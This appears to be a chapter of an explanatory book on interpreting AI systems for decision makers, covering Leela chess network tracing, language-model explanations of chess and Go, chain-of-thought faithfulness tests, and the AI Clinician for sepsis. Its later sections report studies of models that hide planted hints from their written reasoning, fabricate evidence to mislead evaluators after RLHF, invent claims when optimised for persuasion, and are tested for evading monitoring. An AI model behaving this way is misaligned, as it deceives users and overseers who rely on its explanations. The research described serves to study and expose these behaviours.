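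A hospital manager or an official has to judge the system rather than learn to make its decisions, so puzzles would be the wrong kind of help. Concept probes would be more useful, if a specialist ran them. A probe might, for example, find no trace of a patient's kidney function in the network of a system that recommends treatments. That would be a good reason to ask the developer more questions, though the network could still hold the information in a form too complicated for a simple probe to detect. If the probe did find kidney function, the official would still need to know whether changing it alters the system's recommendations.

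## Leela Chess Zero: tracing the computation inside the network

A concept probe can show that a network holds information about king safety, but not that this information affects its moves. To find out, researchers trace the computation. They find where a piece of information sits inside the network, change it there, and check whether the output changes. Much of this work uses the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, because anyone can download its network and alter it. (Leela Zero, which Go professionals used, is a different program.)

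Leela normally combines its network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network without the search. On its own, the network has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. The researchers wanted to know whether it plays this well only by recognising patterns in the current position, such as a knight attacking two pieces, or also by working out future moves internally.

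The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and in each layer it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads copy information from some squares to others. Each head has 4,096 entries, one for every pair of squares, which set how much information passes between them.

### Activation patching and ablation

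In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black can only take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A person who finds the knight move has normally seen the rook move first. To test whether the network's choice also depends on the rook move, the researchers took these steps:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability of the knight move.
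2. They changed one small detail of the board that made a large difference to the network's choice, ran the network again, and saved its internal numbers.
3. They ran the original puzzle once more, but at one square in one layer they swapped in the numbers saved from the altered board.
4. They let the network finish and measured how far the probability of the knight move fell.

This procedure is called activation patching ("activations" are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). If the probability falls sharply, that square held information the network needed at that layer. In ablation, a blunter test, researchers set some of the activations to zero and see how the network's output changes.

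Patching is less informative when the original and altered boards differ too much, because nearly every square will then seem important. Jenner and colleagues therefore used a weaker version of Leela to filter the changes. They kept those that had a large effect on the stronger network's move and a small effect on the weaker one's, because such changes would mostly not affect a network that relied on simple patterns.

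### Future moves inside the network

The researchers tested about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and the weaker version does not. They measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the right move:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability. A probability of 50 per cent has log odds of 0, and a fall of 1.88 brings it down to 13 per cent. This was the average fall when the researchers patched, in layer 10, the square where the player's next move but one would land, which is h4 in the example. They also took the largest fall from any of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle. It averaged only 0.55, enough to turn 50 per cent into 37.

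The important information is on the altered square in the early layers, on h4 in the middle layers, and on g6, where the knight is about to land, in the late layers. One attention head in layer 12 often seems to move this information from the future move's square to the present move's. When Jenner and colleagues set the one entry in this head that connects those two squares to zero, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

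The researchers also trained a probe to identify the square of the future move. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. The patching and ablation results are strong evidence that the network also uses this information. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they don't know the exact procedure it follows. They examined only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares several.

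*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. When Cruz interfered with the squares involved in one promising line, the network often switched to the first move of another. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the player's fourth move, counting the present one, although a probe could identify that move's square only with low accuracy.

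The mechanism depends on the type of position. The head in layer 12 has its largest effect when the opponent immediately captures the piece that has just moved, as in the knight puzzle. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Jenner and colleagues' filter favoured positions with an immediate capture. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's move in 83 per cent of their puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the collection they started from. Their account of how the information travels therefore fits sacrifices better than it fits chess in general.

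### Right moves that the last layers override

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solved. That suited their question, but it meant they could not see what happens when the network looks ahead and still gets the move wrong.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined what the network would play if it stopped early. They used a technique called the logit lens, which switches off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passes the result to the output. They then had these shortened networks play against one another. The network cut off after layer 11 had a rating of 1,121. Restoring the last three layers one at a time raised the rating to 1,361, then 1,731 and finally 2,264. However, the complete network failed some puzzles that the shortened versions had solved.

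An expanded version of the paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examines 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. The researchers included only puzzles in which the network also gave more than 50 per cent probability to each of the player's later moves in the winning line when shown the position before that move. The network can therefore play the rest of the combination and fails only at the start. In 68.3 per cent of the puzzles, it instead chooses a quiet move, broadly one that neither captures anything nor gives check.

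Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the look-ahead working normally. Patching again showed information moving from the future move's square to the present move's square. When the single entry in layer 12 was set to zero, the log odds of the right move again fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe could still predict the future move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Probes on random networks also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so some of that gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

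### One puzzle, layer by layer

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, which gives check and forces checkmate. According to Stockfish, every other move leaves Black worse off by the equivalent of more than four pawns. The table shows the probability of three moves at different depths of the network.

| Move | After layer 0 | After layer 11 | After layer 12 | After layer 13 | Output |
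|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The network ranks the capture first at every layer shown until the last. Support for the capture peaks after layer 12, where information about future moves reaches the square of the current move. Two layers later, the network would instead retreat its queen to c8 and lose.

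The look-ahead still has an effect at that point. When the researchers set the single entry in layer 12 to zero, the final probability of the capture fell further, from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The network's value estimate gives Black a 99.8 per cent chance of winning after the capture and about a 99 per cent chance of losing after the queen's withdrawal. The network can therefore evaluate both moves correctly once they have been played, but its choice of move does not reflect those evaluations.

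### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was responsible. To measure it, they took concepts from Stockfish's scoring formula, such as king safety, and calculated for each layer:

preference = Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here p(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, c is the concept's score, and the sum runs over all legal moves. In an invented example, a withdrawal raises king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 30. A layer that gives the withdrawal a probability of 0.1 and the sacrifice 0.9 has a preference of −25, while a layer that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a preference of +10. In the real network, early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

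This correlation could be a coincidence, so the researchers tested it with steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a layer's activity to push the network towards or away from a behaviour. At layer 13, they pushed the network to place less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It then chose the right move in 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. Steering in random directions helped far less.

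This is good evidence that a preference for safe play causes many of the overrides. It does not show how the network implements that preference, and Stockfish's definition of a threat may only approximate what the network computes. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but steered only one network.

The network learned to match the results of Leela's tree search, so the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles to check whether the training was at fault. The search's most visited move was the right one in 99.4 per cent of them, so training would have taught the right move if such positions had come up. They probably never did, because safe play is sensible in most games, whereas people collect puzzles because the winning move is surprising.

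The complete program also finds the right move in forgotten puzzles if it searches for long enough. The search takes longer to find the move because its probability is low, as in the invented example about move 37. An agent that acts directly on its policy would have no search to correct the policy's mistakes.

### A true statement that explains the wrong move

Leela's network looks ahead, but look-ahead is the wrong explanation for the queen's withdrawal to c8. That explanation would lead people to assume that the network had found something good about c8 a few moves later, when the look-ahead had favoured the capture. Look-ahead is also a poor explanation of moves in ordinary positions, where nobody has shown that it determines the choice of move.

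The steering results imply that about 450 of the 10,000 general puzzles were forgotten ones. That is about 4.5% of all the puzzles, but about 40% of those the network failed. The explanation would therefore be wrong most often when the network had made a mistake, which is when a person most needs an accurate one.

Heat maps can mislead because people use them to support untested explanations. Here, experiments support every step of the explanation, but readers can still go wrong by assuming that a process inside the network determines its final choice. A hospital manager who learns that a treatment system "considers long-term outcomes" should ask how often those outcomes determine the recommendation, and what overrides them when they don't.

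Researchers have also found plans inside agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck. They could read a plan from the agent's internal activity and alter it. Sandmann and colleagues cite two of these studies, Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), as evidence that the planning mechanisms affect what the agents do. Such a plan would be more useful to an operator than a general statement about look-ahead, because it concerns the decision at hand and the operator could see it before the agent acts.

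However, if altering the plan changes the action, this shows that the plan influences the agent, but not that the agent always follows it. Leela's look-ahead also has influence in the forgotten puzzles, since removing it makes the right move even less likely, but the network plays a different move even with the look-ahead intact. To rely on a displayed plan, an operator would need to know how often the agent carries it out.

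### How much researchers can now trace

Researchers use patching and ablation to test parts of a network they already have a reason to examine. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) attempted a more comprehensive analysis of BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. For each part of each layer, they trained a substitute that does approximately the same calculation with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time (a sparse decomposition). They aim for each feature to have one meaning that a person can name, such as "a square that the opponent's rook defends". The researchers then weaken a feature, record how the move probabilities and later features change, and draw a diagram of the features with the largest effects.

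They work through a position in which White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent. It gives 35.8 per cent to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 per cent to a queen capture on d7. The researchers tested three parts of the diagram:

- The checkmate works because a white bishop on d3 also attacks h7. When the researchers cut the connections that carry this information in three features, the probability of the checkmate fell to 23.4 per cent. When they pushed harder against the same features, it fell to 0.7 per cent.
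- Black's rook cannot defend h7 because a knight stands in its way. When the researchers copied the "rook defends this square" feature onto h7, the probability fell to 9.3 per cent.
- White has a pawn on g2 that has no part in the checkmate. When the researchers switched off the feature that registers it, the probability rose to 90.6 per cent.

Lin and colleagues conclude from the last result that the network gives too much weight to defence, which makes it less sensitive to an immediate win. This agrees with Sandmann and colleagues' finding. The pawn has a large and clear effect, but the evidence for the proposed steps behind it is weaker. When the researchers changed a feature that represents a threat from the opponent's rook, the probability of the pawn capture on g7 fell only from 35.8 to 32.6 per cent.

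The method still depends heavily on people. The researchers wrote a rule by hand for each feature they checked, then counted how often the feature was active where it should be under that rule. Their main table lists 21 features, although the numbering within a single layer runs past 16,000. The feature for a player's own pawns matched its rule every time. Another feature, which they interpret as marking squares for a checkmate by queen or rook, matched its rule in only 64.5 per cent of the cases where it was active. Three chess players also rated how consistent the features were, from 1 to 5. The features from the two kinds of substitute scored 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's original units. This is a clear improvement, but some features remain unreadable, and Lin and colleagues report that language models cannot yet interpret them reliably.

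These analyses need relatively little computing time. Cruz ran every experiment in two days on one ordinary graphics card, and Sandmann and colleagues estimate that their main results take two to three days on a workstation. It is harder to find people who understand both the network and the field in which it works. A chess program can check their claims about a position, but a medical team would need doctors to judge whether a feature corresponds to, say, early kidney failure.

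The tracing may also need repeating, because a computation traced at one setting of a network may take a somewhat different route at another. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and has a setting for their rating. Litman disabled each of its 128 attention heads at ratings from 700 to 2,500. As the rating rose, the average depth of the heads that influenced a knight fork increased by 0.88 of a layer, although the network's weights did not change.

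### What someone who cannot read the evidence could use

Officials and managers can judge a prediction about behaviour, though few could judge whether a patching experiment used suitable altered boards. In Lin and colleagues' example, the prediction is that the network will play the checkmate if the g2 pawn is removed. Anyone who has a copy of the program and knows the rules of chess can test this by setting up the position without the pawn. The probability of the checkmate then rises from 28.8 to 91.7 per cent. Like the broken ring of stones in Go, the test lets a non-specialist confirm that the decision depends on something it should not.

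Such a test cannot confirm the account of what happens inside the network, so a decision maker has to trust the researchers who chose the positions, named the features and decided which results to present. Their choices can affect the conclusion even when every experiment is sound, as the restriction to solved puzzles did. The decision maker also depends on the developer to provide the network actually in use. Jenner and colleagues studied a version of Leela they had adjusted to ignore earlier positions in the game, because this made patching easier. Sandmann and colleagues used the original for most of their experiments and confirmed that forgotten puzzles occur in both versions.

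Leela's network and Jenner and colleagues' code are public, so a second team could make that correction by running the same tests on the cases the first had left out. With a commercial treatment system, outsiders would need the developer to give them access. An official who cannot read the evidence can still make such access a condition of approval, and can ask the outside team to choose its own cases, including ones where the system was wrong.

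## Language models: explanations in written words

Written explanations are accessible to managers and officials, few of whom can read a diagram of a network's features. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain in writing another system, such as a chess engine, or its own answers. In either case, the explanation may be well written but give the wrong reasons.

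### A chess network's concepts, written up

GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, knows the vocabulary of chess but plays badly. It found a checkmate in one move in only 56.4 per cent of test positions. Leela's network plays very well but outputs only numbers. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, combined the two in these steps:

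1. They used Stockfish to score 200,000 positions for concepts such as king safety. For each concept they kept the 10,000 positions with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
2. They trained a concept probe on one late layer of Leela's network to tell the two groups apart. The probe gives any new position a score for the concept.
3. To explain a move, they scored the positions before and after it and ranked the concepts by how much their scores had changed.
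4. They gave GPT-4o the top concepts, a chess engine's evaluation and a list of the attacks on the board, and asked it for a comment.

In one position, Black moves the queen to d3. On its own, GPT-4o wrongly wrote that the move avoided exchanges. When given the engine's evaluation, it wrongly described a threat to capture a rook with check. When also given the concepts, which included Black's passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop), it wrote that the queen supports the advance of a pawn on c3. The researchers marked no errors in that comment.

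Five strong club players then rated the correctness of comments on 50 moves and marked the kinds of error they found. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| | GPT-4o alone | With engine | With engine and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Error: illegal move or missing piece | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Error: immediate tactics | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
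| Error: long-term advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Error: overall evaluation | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Comments people posted on a chess forum scored 0.62 for correctness, but they were about half as long, so they had fewer chances for mistakes. The concepts mainly reduced errors a reader could catch by looking at the board. Errors about long-term advantage and the overall evaluation, which a beginner is unlikely to notice, stayed about as common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the comments on beginners, who are the main audience for commentary.

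The ratings measure whether a comment is true of the position, not whether it reflects Leela's reasons for the move. A move changes many concept scores as a side effect, so the concept whose score changes most may not be the reason Leela preferred the move. GPT-4o also adds its own chess analysis. When the researchers told it only that a position contained a checkmate in one, its success rate rose from 56.4 to 73.6 per cent. A concept can therefore help GPT-4o find a good reason for a move even if that reason played no part in Leela's choice.

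### Checking the commentary automatically

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues also built an automatic judge from a GPT model with access to a chess engine. It gave GPT-4o's unaided comments 0.79 for relevance, while the human players gave them 0.49. For the forum comments, the two scores were almost the same (0.51 and 0.52). The automatic judge may favour text that resembles its own. It also did not score correctness.

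*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) gives an example of fluent but false commentary that received nearly perfect marks from this judge. Its method splits a comment into separate claims and uses chess tools to check the factual ones, such as a claim that a knight attacks the queen. A language model still judges claims about strategy by comparing them with experts' notes. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) keeps a language model as the judge but gives it Stockfish's evaluations and expected lines for three moves.

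Changes in an engine's evaluation are also a poor guide to which moves are worth explaining. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a commentary system that wrote most about the moves with the largest changes in evaluation. It wrote at length about shifts of 0.1 to 0.3 of a point, which human commentators ignore, and skipped sacrifices and quiet winning moves that hardly changed the evaluation. A version that used the engine's internal activity wrote more when something like king safety or the pawn structure changed abruptly.

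### Go and other agents

*Mixing Expert Knowledge* presents LoGos, a language model that recommends Go moves and explains them. LoGos was trained on 10 million positions with KataGo's analysis and on 100,000 human comments. The analysis shows which moves are good, and the comments show how people talk about them, but training on both doesn't ensure that the model's explanation fits the move it recommends.

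LoGos can recommend a suitable move but explain it inaccurately, according to *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which tested whether a further-trained version used Go terms correctly. A stone or group is in atari when the opponent can capture it with the next move, so adding or removing a single stone can change whether the term applies. The model did not reliably change its answer when the board changed, and it made more mistakes with larger groups. Go players can check an atari at a glance, but most readers of a report on a medical system could not check its terms so easily.

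Researchers have tried to tie written explanations more closely to the engine's analysis. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) takes about 10,000 game reviews in which stronger players advise weaker ones. For each position, it adds KataGo's win rates, score estimates, expected move sequences and predictions of who will own each point, so that a program can compare a written reason with this data. The comparison can expose claims that contradict KataGo, but not errors that KataGo shares, such as wrongly claiming that a ring of stones is safe.

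For other agents, a language model can translate between the user and the explanation methods that specialists already use. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a question in plain words and selects a suitable tool. One tool finds the measurements that most affected an action, another shows the outcome the agent expects, and another simulates what would have happened under a different action. The system chose the right tool with high accuracy. But the answer still depends on that tool, and a user who receives it as a smooth paragraph may not learn that the tool was, say, an attribution method with the weaknesses that Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

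Language models can also describe an agent from records of its behaviour. *From Actions to Words* turns an agent's observations and actions into text and asks a language model to summarise the agent's policy. In its large user study, people preferred these summaries to clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and identified agents at least as well with them. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train the language model to explain agents' decisions. People and language models predicted those decisions more accurately from these explanations than from explanations produced by other training methods. Correct predictions alone do not show that an explanation reflects how the agent made its decision.

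### Why a model's own account can be wrong

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Specialists call this text a chain of thought (CoT) and the models reasoning models. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or part of a word, and the model receives a reward for a correct final answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, training does not penalize a false step that still leads to the right answer.

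This text may not show how the model reached its answer, although a reader may assume it does. Davies and Bearman (2026) explain why in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. The network may have settled on an answer as soon as it processed the question, then written the reasoning to justify it. Or the network may need the extra computation that comes with writing more words, even though the words do not describe that computation.

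Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning and estimated that 244 of them presented it as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, the share was 38 per cent (16 of 42).

### Planted hints

Nobody can read a model's true reasons directly, so researchers plant one. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they assume that the hint caused the change and check whether the written reasoning mentions it:

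faithfulness rate = answers changed by the hint whose reasoning mentions it / all answers changed by the hint

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what changed its answer.

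Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints pointed to a wrong answer, which some attributed to a Stanford professor, to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, or to a stolen answer key. The models changed 10,276 answers to match the hints, and mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to a model's size.

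Models mentioned the stolen key 79.4 per cent of the time, the professor 53.9 per cent, and the supposed earlier answer 35.5 per cent. The professor case is the most worrying for a decision maker. If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis while asking for an opinion, the model may adopt it and give only medical reasons for it.

These rates depend heavily on the details of the test, so an official learns very little from a single faithfulness rate quoted by a developer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's version and 74.8 per cent in Young's, which used more explicit hints and a broader definition of a mention. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59 per cent for the same model with their own version, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The rate also depends on the judge. Young's main judge,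 a Claude model, gave Qwen3.5-27B a rate of 68.3 per cent, while a combination of keyword matching and three other models gave it 98.9 per cent for the same hinted answers.

Users may also never see the reasoning, and the final answer often leaves out the hint. When Young searched for keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning.

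*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that part of the apparent unfaithfulness in hint tests is merely incompleteness, which is different from giving a false reason. That is a fair defence of the reasoning a model does write down, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what decided the answer if the model left that out.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and found models that gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. Reasoning models also did this, but less often.

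### When written reasoning is informative

Most planted hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests what happens when hints are harder to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 hard mathematics questions that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which made a lucky guess unlikely. Each question came with one of 131 hints about the answer, some of which were small puzzles.

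METR looked at 21,272 runs in which the model could not have worked out the clue without written reasoning. The reasoning plausibly failed both to show the main steps and to mention the clue in only three of those runs, and those three may have been labelling errors.

METR's standard is less demanding than the one in the hint tests. A text that sets out the clue's arithmetic correctly passes even if it attributes the numbers to a dream. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with hard clues. A reader could trust the written steps of a long calculation much more than a statement about where its starting point came from.

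METR also gave the reasoning, without the clue, to a second language model and asked it whether the answer came from a clue or from real work on the problem. The second model detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of those that did not. So a text can be very useful evidence even when it is unfaithful as an explanation. But the second model only had to detect one known kind of behaviour, and METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues.

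METR's argument applies to tasks that a model cannot do without writing, and newer models can do more without it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks with no written reasoning, according to Davies and Bearman. They add that Astra's reasoning seemed less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. OpenAI notes that its concerns rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so the tests do not measure how often an ordinary explanation is false. Anthropic's own scores still show some unfaithful reasoning, but less in its more powerful models.

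Nobody can yet properly compare the leading companies on faithfulness. Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things, and Google DeepMind does not report faithfulness systematically in its safety reports. A model's written reasoning can also become hard to read. When OpenAI published examples from some of its agents, it printed plain-language interpretations beside them. Readers who rely on these interpretations have to trust that they are accurate, as well as trusting the model.

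### Predicting the next answer

An explanation that is sometimes false may still help people anticipate what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Another language model then predicts what the first would answer for a real patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculate

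gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 per cent. All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. They helped most with predictions about diabetes and least with moral dilemmas.

Explanations by a model from a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, worked almost as well when that model had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the average gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from other families. The models' own explanations did better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings. But the small difference also means that most of the benefit came from information that a model from another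 family could have supplied.

About 6 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had accepted the principle would have expected it to continue again. The predictors in this study were all language models, so the gains may differ for human readers. A doctor or an official can check an explanation the same way, by changing one detail of a case and seeing whether the new answer fits the explanation.

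Such a check needs to be run more than once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can change both its answer and its explanation when asked the same question again. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers less accurate.

### Training on human approval

Developers also train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and its predictions serve as the reward. If people approve of some wrong answers, training can favour whatever made those answers convincing.

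Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with two small models, one for questions about long texts and one for programming. For the first, 35 experienced readers saw the model's argument for its answer and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They were paid more for correct judgements. For the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it. The researchers tried two rewards for the reading task, one based on judgements of similar arguments and one on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they imitated a hurried human check by rewarding any program that passed two simple tests.

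| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training hardly made the answers more correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the evaluators had not become careless.

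The trained reading model produced more convincing fabricated evidence, including statistics, and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The earlier version's arguments had sometimes switched from one answer to the other, which readers noticed. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own simple tests, which faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. But the models are very weak by today's standards, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether evaluators with more time would have done better.

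Later work found similar effects with other measures. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with the highest satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and statements that are true but deceptive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a simulated listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. Chua and Evans also report evidence that training with a model of human preferences makes answers less faithful, which may partly explain why reasoning models do better on hint tests.

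Persuasive language models can also help people reach correct answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while a Claude model or a paid human tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. The odds of a correct answer were higher under truthful persuasion than under deceptive persuasion, by a factor of about 2.5 with human persuaders and about 4.6 with the model. The difference was larger with the model because it helped people more than the human persuaders did when arguing for the right answer, and harmed them more when arguing for the wrong one.

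## Sepsis treatment: recommendations shown to intensive-care doctors

Wen and colleagues knew the right answers when they tested how often language models misled people, but doctors treating sepsis rarely do. Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill, but nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, and practice varies widely.

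*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to derive better doses from hospital records. Researchers have since shown the system's recommendations to practising intensive-care doctors, with and without explanations.

### A table of 750 patient states

The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. Its makers built it in these steps:

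1. They divided each patient's record into four-hour periods and described each period by 48 items, such as age, blood pressure and blood test results.
2. A program sorted similar periods into 750 groups, which serve as the states.
3. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, the lowest being none. The 25 combinations are the actions.
4. For each state and action, they counted how often patients had moved on to each other state.
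5. They set a reward of +100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who had died.
6. A program calculated the value of every action in every state and picked the best action for each state.

The value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

where p(s′ | s, a) is the share of past patients who moved to state s′, R is any reward received there, and V is the value of continuing from there with the best actions. In an invented example, 80 of 100 patients who received a vasopressor moved to a state worth 60, and the other 20 moved to one worth −20. The vasopressor's value is 0.99 × (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 20), or 43.6. If only 60 of 100 patients who received fluid reached the better state, fluid is worth 27.7, and the system recommends the vasopressor.

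The AI Clinician is a table with 750 rows and 25 columns, not a deep network. A doctor could look up any entry and ask how many past patients it represents. The rows are harder to understand, because each one is a cluster of similar measurements with no medical name.

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) had already described a deep version without the groups in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) write that more recent deep networks may be more accurate than the AI Clinician, but that nobody has a reliable way to measure their performance.

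### Judging a policy from old records

A Go program can test a new policy by playing thousands of games with it. A hospital can't let an untested policy treat patients, so researchers estimate how past patients would have fared under it. This is called off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician's makers used a weighted average of past outcomes:

estimated value = Σ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Gᵢ is the outcome for patient i. The weight wᵢ compares how likely the policy and the doctors were to choose the treatments the patient received. For each four-hour period, one divides the policy's probability of choosing that period's treatment by the doctors' probability. Multiplying the results for all the periods gives the weight. For this calculation, the makers assumed that the policy takes its recommended action 99 per cent of the time and shares the remaining 1 per cent among the other actions.

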